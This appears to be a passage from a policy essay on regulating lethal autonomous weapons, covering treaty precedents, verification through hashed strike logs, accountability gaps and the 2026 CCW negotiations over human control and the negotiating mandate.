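| Positive obligations | Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions; Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty | Close |
| Components of control | 36 sets of principles for artificial intelligence | Loose |

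Article 48 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states the principle of distinction, and later articles turn it into detailed rules. The proposed treaty's bans and positive obligations would do the same for its general obligation to maintain human control. Human Rights Watch added that this obligation would cover algorithms "throughout the targeting process", including AI decision-support systems, which the 2019 text had left unclear. Stop Killer Robots later moved towards a weaker model, that of Article 1 of the Arms Trade Treaty, which only states aims, when it called human control a "core purpose".

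The older treaties on chemical weapons, mines and cluster munitions go further than the Campaign requested by also forbidding stockpiling, transfer and helping others break the rules. The chemical treaty protects civilian industry by covering only toxic chemicals intended as weapons. A similar rule would not distinguish a drone whose operator picks the target from one that picks its own, because both are weapons.

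Campaigners often cite the advance ban on blinding lasers, and the ICRC (2026) did so again in August. The ban did not harm civilian technology, since surgeons still use lasers on eyes. However, it covers only use and transfer. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) describes blinding lasers as an exotic niche that armies could give up with little loss. But armies expect autonomy to speed up their attacks, free them from relying on radio links and let one person operate many weapons. The laser ban shows that states can prohibit a weapon in advance, but it is poor evidence that they will give up one they want this much.

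The reasoning behind the ban on uncontrollable systems has a better precedent in the debate over chemical and biological weapons. In 1969 the UN Secretary-General reported that people could control chemical and biological agents in the air only as far as they could predict the weather. The General Assembly then condemned the use of such weapons by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions, noting that their effects were "often uncontrollable and unpredictable". But the treaties that followed banned the agents themselves, which a laboratory can identify, so nobody has to measure how controllable a weapon is.

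Human Rights Watch relied on the idea of dignity in human rights law to support the proposed ban on targeting people. Its example from a weapons treaty concerns the dignity of cluster-munition victims, which is a reason to help survivors but does not explain why states banned the weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) offers closer precedents. States have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and bullets that explode inside the body but not explosive shells for use against vehicles. States banned these weapons because they were indiscriminate or caused needless suffering, so the precedents support the campaigners' conclusion more than their argument from dignity.

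Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty is a useful model for the positive obligations. Before exporting arms, a state must assess whether the buyer might use them to violate humanitarian law, and must refuse the export if an overriding risk remains. A commander's assessment before activating a weapon could follow the same pattern. The 36 AI principles documents provide much weaker support. Although 64% of them mention human control of technology, they are mostly voluntary statements about civilian software.

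### Two treaties that use numbers

The campaigners' proposals contain no figures, but two existing weapons treaties do. One is the CCW's mines protocol, strengthened in 1996. Its technical annex covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90% of these must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. According to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the annex also sets requirements for recording mines and making them detectable.

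Under the United Nations' *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standards unless soldiers mark, fence and monitor the area. Soldiers may leave out the marking and fencing for up to 72 hours if the mines throw fragments in one direction and are right next to the unit that placed them, and if soldiers keep civilians out.

This arrangement suggests how a treaty could limit trade-offs between the components of control. An army may use a long-lasting mine only if it provides a specified kind of supervision. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly let a weapon search for longer only if the army had a working link to it and watched the area continuously.

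The protocol is vaguer about scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires two features only "to the extent feasible": a self-destruct or similar mechanism, and a backup that stops the mine working once it "no longer serves the military purpose". A manufacturer would find it hard to build that condition into a timer. The ICRC uses almost the same words for the backup it wants on autonomous weapons that nobody can deactivate, although it makes both features compulsory.

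A 1907 convention on naval mines, which the ICRC also cites, is more precise. It requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It is perhaps the closest precedent, since its time limit starts when human control is lost.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses numbers to decide what falls outside its ban. A munition with explosive submunitions is exempt if it meets all five of these conditions:

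- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An official could check the first two conditions by looking at a design drawing and weighing a submunition. But the conditions address wide-area effects and unexploded remnants, not mistaken targets. The SMArt 155 and BONUS shells, which each carry two submunitions that search for vehicles, qualify for the exemption. A submunition that detected and destroyed a bus would still have engaged "a single target object". Numerical limits like these could restrict how many strikes an autonomous weapon makes, but meeting them would not show whether it can recognise a tank.

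Numerical limits on mines did not satisfy most governments for long. As the ICRC (2026) pointed out in March, states moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to banning them only a year after agreeing on the limits. However, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all joined the 1996 protocol that set the limits but stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, so the limits bind them even though the ban does not.

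### The case for relying on existing law

In September 2021 the United States told the Geneva expert group that existing humanitarian law, with national measures to implement it, was "sufficient to address the challenges" of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic recorded that December that India, Israel and Russia had taken similar positions. At least 20 individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted new law.

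There are good arguments for the American position. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, and they already prohibit launching a munition without knowing what it might hit. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, bases its recommendations on existing rules and accepts that rigorous weapons reviews should already impose many of the limits it proposes. A treaty could even weaken the law if armies assumed they could do anything it did not mention, although the ICRC wants any new rules to supplement existing ones rather than replace them.

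Weapons reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I are the main national measure. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be able to understand the weapon and predict what it will do, and must review it again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. A reviewer who applied these requirements seriously would reject many of the weapons campaigners want to ban.

But reviews cannot do everything governments rely on them to do. The United States, India and Israel have not joined the Protocol, so its review article does not bind them as a treaty rule. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy, which it can change. Reviewers also judge a weapon in its normal or expected use, so even a sound review will not stop a commander from leaving an approved munition over a city for three days. And each state's reviewers apply its own interpretation of the law,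 usually in secret. The ICRC therefore considers reviews essential but no substitute for agreed international limits.

Portugal proposed a compromise in 2021, a non-binding compilation of the existing law that applies to autonomous weapons, modelled on the Montreux Document, which does the same for private military companies. Australia, India, Russia and the United States welcomed the idea. Austria objected that academics and campaigners had already done the work, and the Philippines called it a "distraction". The compilation would have been valuable if it had required governments to state what they thought the law required in difficult cases. Under the consensus rule, it would more likely have contained only what nobody disputed.

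### Article 36's questions for governments

Article 36 had already invited governments that rely on existing law to explain how that law addresses the twelve points in the group's November 2019 note. Existing law settles some of the note's five questions about what is acceptable much better than others.

| Would this be acceptable? | How far existing law settles the answer |
|---|---|
| A weapon identifies people as targets by their biometrics | Not settled. No rule specifically forbids it, though the ICRC sees a significant risk of unlawful attacks |
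| A weapon identifies groups as targets by perceived race, gender or age | Largely settled, since none of these makes a person a lawful target |
| The characteristics of targets change after activation, and no person certifies the change | Disputed. The ICRC would require a new review, but a government could answer that it had already reviewed the weapon's ability to learn |
| Users know the intended target but not the characteristics that trigger an attack | Not settled |
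| Users do not know what else the weapon might attack | Settled on the ICRC's reading, which treats such an attack as indiscriminate |

The note proposes seven duties. Existing law clearly supports the duty to understand what each strike will do, but no existing rule requires users to set the number of strikes in advance.

The questions are awkward for a government. If it gives the answers campaigners want, a treaty containing them should add little to the obligations it already accepts. Different answers would support Ecuador's statement to the expert group in 2021 that there was "a lack of clarity" about how humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

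A government can reasonably answer that the law depends on the circumstances, which is often true. It can also point out that disagreement about the old rules justifies new ones only if the new ones are clearer. If a treaty required "sufficient" understanding, the same governments could disagree about what "sufficient" means. The campaigners' reply is therefore strongest for the specific parts of their proposal, such as a ban on target profiles that change without approval.

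Existing law also has gaps that interpretation cannot fill. Humanitarian law does not cover policing, and it does little to restrain an arms race, which begins with development and production. The Clinic adds that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions and their protocols would have assumed that only people could apply force, so they had no reason to require human control.

Some governments raised the same objection to a treaty on cluster munitions, claiming that existing law was adequate, but others went ahead with the 2008 convention. According to the Clinic, by December 2021 the convention had ended the use of cluster munitions by its 110 parties, and the United States, which had not joined, had used them in only one strike since the convention's adoption.

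The record since then is less encouraging. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025. That same year, five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. A state that feels threatened can withdraw from a weapons treaty but remains bound by the customary rule of distinction, which is an advantage of existing law and a good reason to build new rules on top of it.

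### Reporting, meetings and national laws

Human Rights Watch devoted one paragraph to how the treaty would be implemented and enforced. It suggested reports by governments, verification, measures to deal with violations and regular meetings of the parties, but left the details for later.

Parties to the 1996 mines protocol meet every year to consult on how it is working, as the United Nations' *Final document* of one such conference explains. A group of experts considers matters arising from the reports that governments submit, according to the United Nations. This system depends on governments describing their own conduct. The chemical weapons treaty goes much further, with an international organisation whose inspectors visit declared factories and take samples.

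National laws would let courts punish people who break the rules. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) repeats the convention's conditions almost word for word, including the limits of ten submunitions and four kilograms, so a manufacturer can read it and know whether a design is legal. Parliaments could not simply copy "meaningful human control" into a criminal law, because such a law has to state which acts are forbidden. They would need to name specific acts, such as building a weapon whose target profile changes without approval, or activating one without recording its search area and time limit.

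### What inspectors could see

Verification is much harder for autonomous weapons than for chemicals or mines. Sauer explains that a treaty would regulate a function (when a machine may select and attack a target) rather than a category of weapon. That function comes mainly from software, which is easy to copy, so an army could pass an inspection one day and load different software the next.

Access to the software would only partly help inspectors, because human control also depends on how a weapon is used. Sauer would accept a frigate's gun that fires automatically at missiles for short periods on the open sea, but would require a person to trigger every shell a tank fires in a city. An inspector in the harbour could examine the frigate's gun, but could not tell when the crew had switched on its automatic mode or what they knew at the time.

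Governments also have a legitimate reason to keep the software secret. Sauer notes that image-recognition networks are easy to fool, and an enemy who obtained a copy could look for patterns that would hide a tank from it. Inspectors could probably check only a few physical features, such as whether a munition has a receiver for an abort command. That would show whether operators could call off the munition, but not whether they ever tried to.

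### Logs and records of review

Because inspectors cannot watch every attack, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies record the data behind each engagement for investigators to examine later. Armies would protect each record with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file is altered even slightly. An army could deposit the code with an international body and keep the file secret. If investigators asked for the file, they could recalculate the code to check whether anyone had altered the record.

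The same technique could show whether a weapon had changed since its review. The reviewers would deposit a hash of the software and target profile they had tested, and the weapon would log a hash of its current version before each strike. If the hashes differed, either someone had changed the software or profile after the review, or the weapon had done so itself. This would make the ban on self-changing profiles one of the easier rules to check, if the hash covered everything that determines what the weapon attacks.

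A hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since it was deposited. An army could falsify the record before depositing it, or deposit nothing. Investigators could compare the number of deposits with the number of strikes known from satellite images and witnesses, but they might not be able to tell whether a particular strike came from an autonomous weapon. A log can show that an officer approved a search area after four minutes, but not whether the officer thought about it.

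Armies would resist handing over strike logs during a war. The United Nations mines protocol offers a compromise, requiring each side to record where it lays mines and to share the records with the other side and the UN Secretary-General after the fighting stops. A side may withhold its records for security reasons while either side's forces are still in the other's territory. Strike logs could follow the same timetable. However, both sides gain from exchanging minefield maps because both want the mines cleared, whereas a strike log may incriminate the army that kept it. A treaty would therefore probably need to let an outside body demand logs after a credible report of civilian deaths.

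Records of weapons reviews would be less sensitive. A government could publish the date of a review, the conditions it approved the weapon for, and the error rate it accepted, without revealing how the sensors work. Other states could not confirm the test results, but they could see that one government had approved a weapon only for open sea while another had approved a similar one for towns. Sauer suggests that governments share case studies of specific weapons and situations. It would be easier for governments to agree on this, but they could choose their best examples.

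These weaknesses matter most for the bans. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. A government that expects a rival to cheat like this will hesitate to give up a weapon it values. Positive obligations are less vulnerable to this problem. Armies already follow many rules of war that no inspector checks, and an army can usually train its operators and limit its search areas without becoming dangerously vulnerable to a rival that does not.

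### Accountability after an unlawful strike

Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic thinks it would be hard to convict a commander who could not predict or control what a weapon did, and that victims would face legal and practical obstacles if they sued the weapon's programmer or manufacturer. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that responsibility is spread so widely among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers that humanitarian law cannot assign it to anyone.

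GIGA overstates the accountability gap. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use, and a commander who launches a weapon without understanding it may be guilty of recklessness. The gap mainly concerns individual criminal guilt. A prosecutor usually has to prove that the accused meant to attack civilians or, in some courts, knowingly took the risk. When several people each make a small mistake, there may be no one who had that intent or knowingly took that risk.

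Suppose a munition destroys a bus and kills 30 people. The testers had seen it mistake buses for military lorries but left this out of the manual. The commander relied on two-day-old pictures, and the operator who might have stopped the strike was watching twelve screens. Under existing law, each of them could blame the others. Under the proposed duties, investigators could ask whether the testers passed on the known errors, whether the commander had recent information, and who gave one operator twelve munitions to supervise. They could find a breach of duty without proving that anyone wanted to kill civilians.

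The treaty would place its duties on states, so a breach would not automatically be a crime. Governments would have to turn those duties into military orders and criminal offences, and decide carefully who is responsible for each duty. If the law simply made the operator responsible for stopping unlawful strikes, the most junior person involved could take the blame for a workload that a commander had chosen.

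Even with these duties, some deaths would be nobody's fault. A well-tested munition that mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a tank will sometimes hit civilians, even if everyone involved has been careful. The Clinic quotes Palestine's demand that states provide victims with "adequate, effective, and prompt reparations". A treaty could require the state that used the weapon to compensate victims without proof of fault. The cluster-munition convention is a partial precedent, since it requires states to help victims in areas under their control, whoever dropped the bombs. Compensation would also give armies a financial reason to keep reducing the error rate after meeting the minimum standard, which a system based only on blame would not.

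## What the Red Cross and governments adopted, changed and refused

The campaigners' elements needed official support to become law, and the ICRC was the first major institution to back most of them. In May 2021 it called for new, legally binding rules and recommended that states:

- ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- ban autonomous weapons that apply force against people
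- restrict all others by limiting their targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and by requiring supervision that lets a person intervene in time

The ICRC's proposal is very close to Article 36's outline of November 2019, which also defined a wide category of weapons, with two bans and duties for everything else in it. The ICRC did not adopt the Campaign's general obligation. It was stricter than both groups in one respect, since it suggested confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

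The 2021 recommendations refer to "human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control", probably because the ICRC derives the requirement for control from existing law. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate told the Geneva expert group in September 2026 that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. On this view, someone who launches a Harpy at an area that contains only enemy radars can have enough control, even though nobody steers the munition afterwards.

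Control over effects is easier to test than "meaningful" control, because a reviewer can ask what the weapon might hit and whether the user could have known. But if existing law requires this control, sceptical governments can ask why they need a treaty. The ICRC answers that its two bans and its limit on targets go beyond existing law.

The ICRC uses the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" when it addresses the public, but has kept it out of the rules it proposes. On 18 November 2026, during the CCW's Review Conference, the ICRC published a statement whose title urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

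### The Red Cross's working paper of August 2026

By the summer of 2026 the expert group had a draft report. In a working paper, the ICRC urged states to keep the draft's characterisation of the weapons, its prohibitions, its measures for exercising human judgement and control, and its duties on testing. It also asked for two additions.

The ICRC proposed a ban on targeting people, which the draft lacked. It would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The first part comes almost word for word from the Mine Ban Treaty, a shrewd choice because most governments have already accepted that language for weapons that a person sets off.

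The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. Earlier versions of the draft contained this limit, but the drafters removed it. The ICRC did not repeat its 2021 call to limit the weapons to places without civilians, perhaps because it saw no chance of success.

Even without the additions, the ICRC considered the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in 2027. Human Rights Watch likewise urged states to adopt the text "in either its current form or a stronger one". A year earlier, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had called a ban on anti-personnel systems critical for protecting civilians, but predicted that the draft would not gain one soon.

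The treaty's supporters took a reasonable gamble in declaring a modest text sufficient. Negotiators could later restore what the draft had lost, but the declaration also let opponents treat the text as the upper limit and bargain down from it.

### How far the two-tier approach spread

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic argued in *Areas of Alignment* (2021) that governments, the ICRC and the Campaign were converging on a treaty combining prohibitions with positive obligations. The paper was useful to diplomats because it set scattered proposals side by side. But its publishers had helped write one of the proposals and sorted the others into their own categories, which tends to make agreement look closer than it is.

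Later proposals show how much room the two-tier approach leaves for disagreement:

| Proposal | What it would ban | What it would regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven European states, including France and Germany, 2022 | Systems operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Other lethal systems with autonomous features |
| Latin American and Caribbean states, Belén Communiqué, 2023 | Left to a binding treaty with "prohibitions and regulations" | The same treaty would maintain meaningful human control |
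| The United States and six allies, 2023 | Systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Other autonomous weapons, through measures that support compliance |

All three proposals can accurately be described as two-tier, but they differ in substance. The European proposal would ban weapons that operate outside an army's own chain of command, which no responsible commander would want because the army would gain nothing from them. The American proposal called its provisions "draft articles", as a treaty would, but drew its prohibitions from existing law. Only the Latin American text made meaningful human control an aim of a new treaty.

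The resemblance is weak evidence that campaigners persuaded anyone. The CCW's full name refers to "prohibitions or restrictions" on the use of weapons, so anyone drafting a protocol would probably start with that division. Humanitarian law also bans some weapons outright and restricts how armies use the rest. The same lawyers and diplomats had been meeting in Geneva and exchanging ideas since 2014.

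Distinctive vocabulary is better evidence of influence. Moyes was writing about "target profiles" in 2019, and the ICRC has used the term in its recommendations since 2021, which suggests that his work influenced at least how the ICRC describes the problem. Article 36 also plausibly influenced the ICRC's proposal to ban targeting people, because it proposed the ban first and the ban does not follow from the structure of existing law. However, the ICRC had been studying the ethics of autonomous weapons for years and could have reached the same conclusion on its own.

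By late 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also supported the two bans. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, he called for prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. His first ban would apply whether a weapon targeted people "by design or in practice", so it might cover the motorcycle profile that a narrower rule would miss.

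### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The expert group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). From 2024, the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments. For most of that time, the draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

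The phrase combined the campaigners' "control" with the American and Israeli "judgement", and "context-appropriate" allowed the amount of each to vary with the weapon and the setting. That flexibility makes sense because a ship's gun at sea and a munition over a town need different safeguards, but "context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate".

The phrase's legal effect depended on where it appeared in the text. The November 2024 draft would have banned systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That was close to the Campaign's first ban. By March 2026, the phrase described a way to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with humanitarian law, ThePrint reported. Under that wording, a weapon without human control would be unlawful only if it led to a breach of another rule.

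The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contained a provision that campaigners had reason to like. States were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those once they had served their purpose. The provision restricted stockpiles, which Article 36's 2024 example of a ban would have allowed. But it applied only to weapons that could never be used lawfully, and very few weapons meet that description.

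### The argument over word order

During the final session, which began on 31 August 2026, Robert in den Bosch suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" no longer describes "control".

Israel welcomed the change in wording. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said the old wording could easily be read as requiring continuing human control over a weapon while it operates. Israel thought people might instead exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

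Britain supported the change for a different reason. It argued that armies rely on rules for approving, testing and maintaining weapons as well as on human control, and that a text focused on one person at one moment might leave out those rules. This is a fair description of how armies work, and the campaigners' own duties on testing and training reflect the same idea. But a government could use it to argue that following these rules makes up for an operator who doesn't know what the weapon is about to hit.

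Greece and Panama preferred the previous order but accepted the new one. Greece did so because the text later states that human beings exercise the control. Bangladesh then pointed out that the text lets humans exercise it "directly or indirectly", and warned that this might allow their involvement to become remote or procedural.

Ireland proposed that people should keep the ability to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates. Singapore objected that this would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The objection is right about missile-defence guns, but it does not justify exempting a munition that circles for hours.

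The group also argued about whether its list of practical measures, on matters such as the types of target and the time and area of operation, was compulsory. The ICRC held that all of the measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It pointed out that the list set no maximum area or duration, and that some items required only that a user "can" impose a limit, not that the user does. It warned that diluting such general measures further would make them meaningless. Canada did not regard the measures as obligations that all apply together, because the right ones depend on the circumstances.

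### The report of 4 September 2026

The group received a revised draft of its report on 3 September, the day before the session was due to end, according to UNODA's list of documents. On the Friday evening the chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline and still officially finish on time. The group then adopted the report by consensus.

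The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had reached agreement. Under the consensus rule, this meant that no state had objected, and several governments said on the record that they thought they had accepted little.

In den Bosch presented the result to the Review Conference's preparatory committee the following week. His summary and the delegations' reactions, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, show how the report compares with what the campaigners had proposed:

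| Element | Campaigners' proposal | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Maintain meaningful human control over the use of force | Control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ban on uncontrollable systems | Ban their development, production and use | Prohibitions based on existing humanitarian law, with no limit on systems that modify their own mission parameters |
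| Ban on systems that target people | Yes | None |
| Understanding | Users sufficiently understand the weapon and its surroundings | People can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances |
| Predictability | Minimum standards of predictability and reliability | Measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, without technical detail on testing |
| Time and area | Users limit both | Measures for exercising control, with no maximum figures |
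| Policing | Covered | Not covered |

The report comes closest to the proposals in its requirement that people can understand what a weapon is likely to do in different circumstances. This resembles Article 36's first positive obligation, although the report is not binding. The report also covers more than the experts' May 2023 report, in which governments agreed that they must not use weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The United States singled out two advances, the report's characterisation of the weapons and its explanation of how control and human judgement are related.

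The ban on targeting people was not the only measure campaigners lost. France's list of elements missing from the report includes a rule on when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it, and a limit on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. The second omission is particularly damaging because a ban on target profiles that change without human approval was the clearest part of the campaigners' ban on uncontrollable systems and one of the easiest to verify.

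Panama regretted that the text left gaps in the practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and that it omitted ethical considerations. Without those considerations, the text treats human control as a way of obeying existing rules. The campaigners also value human control for its own sake, because they believe a person should decide whether another person dies.

The change in the applicable law received less attention. Panama and Bangladesh had wanted autonomous weapons to comply with international law generally, "in particular" humanitarian law. Israel feared that this would add obligations from other bodies of law. The United States suggested a narrower formula, which Canada and Britain supported. Robert in den Bosch later described the agreed standard as international law applicable in armed conflict. The report contains nothing on how police should use armed drones.

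### Who weakened the text

Austria told the preparatory committee that the outcome was well below its expectations. It said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. On the final day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that resistance from the two countries had made agreement uncertain.

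In the public debate, Israel and Britain argued for the new word order, Singapore resisted a duty to remain able to act throughout an operation, and Canada opposed treating the measures as cumulative. The United States told the committee that the group had not had enough time to agree on how existing rules apply or on when states should review modified systems. Wanting changes did not always mean opposing regulation. Canada, for example, preferred the original phrase about human judgement and control but accepted the new one for the sake of consensus.

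Türkiye joined the consensus on terms that would further reduce the report's effect. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the word "must" in the text only reflects obligations that each state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph on weapons reviews gave it no new obligations. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

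Human Rights Watch concluded that the report left out some of the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. That was probably the right judgement, since even a poor starting text would have been worth accepting to get a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The campaigners did not get that mandate in November.

### Majorities outside the consensus rule

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025 with 156 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots. The resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Neither that resolution nor the committee's vote in October 2026 could oblige the CCW to negotiate.

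Votes of this kind also overstate support for a treaty, because a government can vote for "future negotiations" without committing to a date, a forum or a binding result. Fewer states back narrower proposals. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later more than 70 had taken that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, just over half of all parties.

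Edwards reports the Campaign's broadest count, in which 130 countries support a legally binding instrument and about a dozen oppose one. Campaigners have an interest in counting generously, but supporters clearly outnumber opponents. The opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened on 16 November 2026 and lost its first day to a Russian objection to the agenda. Much of the bargaining then took place in closed meetings. The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who writes as a supporter of a treaty. Løvold records how the proposed mandate changed:

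| Stage | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
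| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

A clear majority had backed the first version, and a dozen states had wanted to finish within a year. Each later version was meant to bring in Russia and the United States. At the end, Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

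The change of verb to "elaborate" may be the smaller loss, because a mandate to "elaborate" can begin a real treaty negotiation. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted one five years later. The new mandate also goes slightly further than the old one, because states are now to produce an instrument rather than just the elements of one.

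The deletion of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious. A protocol binds the states that join it, but an "instrument" could be a political declaration, which the Campaign had ruled out as a substitute in 2019. "Prohibitions and restrictions" described the basic structure of the campaigners' proposal, and Russia refused the phrase even though it comes almost directly from the convention's own title. States can still propose bans under the mandate, but they cannot claim that the parties have already agreed to include them.

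The consensus rule also applies to every later stage. Løvold points out that governments would have to decide at a future meeting whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, and either Russia or the United States could refuse.

### The American and Russian reasons

At the preparatory committee in September, Russia's delegate said that international law, including humanitarian law, already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions or prohibitions. It claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It considered human control important for obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

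Letting every government choose its own method largely defeats the purpose of a common rule. One army could require a commander to study the search area while another required only that someone switch the weapon on, and both could report that they had kept human control.

The American statement was much friendlier. The United States praised the experts' report as a collective success and did not explicitly reject a binding instrument. It argued that the group needed more time, and asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year and subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about how they apply the law, because the technology and military practice are changing quickly.

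The argument that testing, accountability and the review of modified systems needed more expert work is persuasive, and France, which was willing to negotiate, agreed with it. But delegates could do that work during a negotiation, as they have for other weapons treaties. Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not resolve the disagreements left from the final week. Repeated discussion had clarified positions, but a government with no deadline and no treaty at stake had little reason to make concessions.

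By 16 November, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that the US and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. Their arguments differ, but either country's objection is enough to block consensus.

India also urged caution, warning against stigmatising emerging technologies, whereas the Campaign wants a ban partly because it would create stigma. Careful drafting cannot remove this disagreement, although a treaty limited to positive obligations might reduce it.

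### Negotiating somewhere else

After the conference, Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome called into question whether the current framework was viable. Human Rights Watch and the Clinic had already set out alternatives in *An Agenda for Action* in 2022. States could start an independent process, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or use the General Assembly, as they did for the treaties on the arms trade and nuclear weapons.

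The General Assembly can adopt a treaty that a few states have blocked in consensus negotiations, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the final conference. Supporters took the finished draft to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India abstained, but China joined the treaty in 2020. Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons do not yet have a finished draft, and the September report has far too little detail to serve as one.

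Panama pointed to an unusual option in Article 8 of the CCW. Any party may propose an additional protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to consider it. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. The Campaign's count of 66 parties ready to negotiate would be just enough if they all supported this procedure, which is far from certain. The conference would also have to adopt the protocol the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would argue that they still had a veto, so Article 8 might lead to negotiations but no treaty.

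Many governments that want progress still prefer the CCW. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject to another forum, because separate processes could deepen divisions. South Korea wanted every major state involved, and Japan stressed that the CCW's parties include the "major players". India objected to parallel sets of rules.

These statements have a strong argument behind them. The law of war protects civilians only if it binds the armies fighting near them. A new treaty without the United States, Russia, Israel, China, India and Türkiye would not restrain many of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons, and most of the states that joined might never have planned to buy any. A strict treaty with that membership could protect fewer people than a modest protocol that the major powers obeyed.

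The argument depends on a modest protocol being available, but twelve years of talks have not produced one, and Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". The choice for the next few years may therefore be between an outside treaty without the major powers and no treaty. The outside treaty would then be better if it changed the behaviour of anyone who makes, buys or supplies these weapons.

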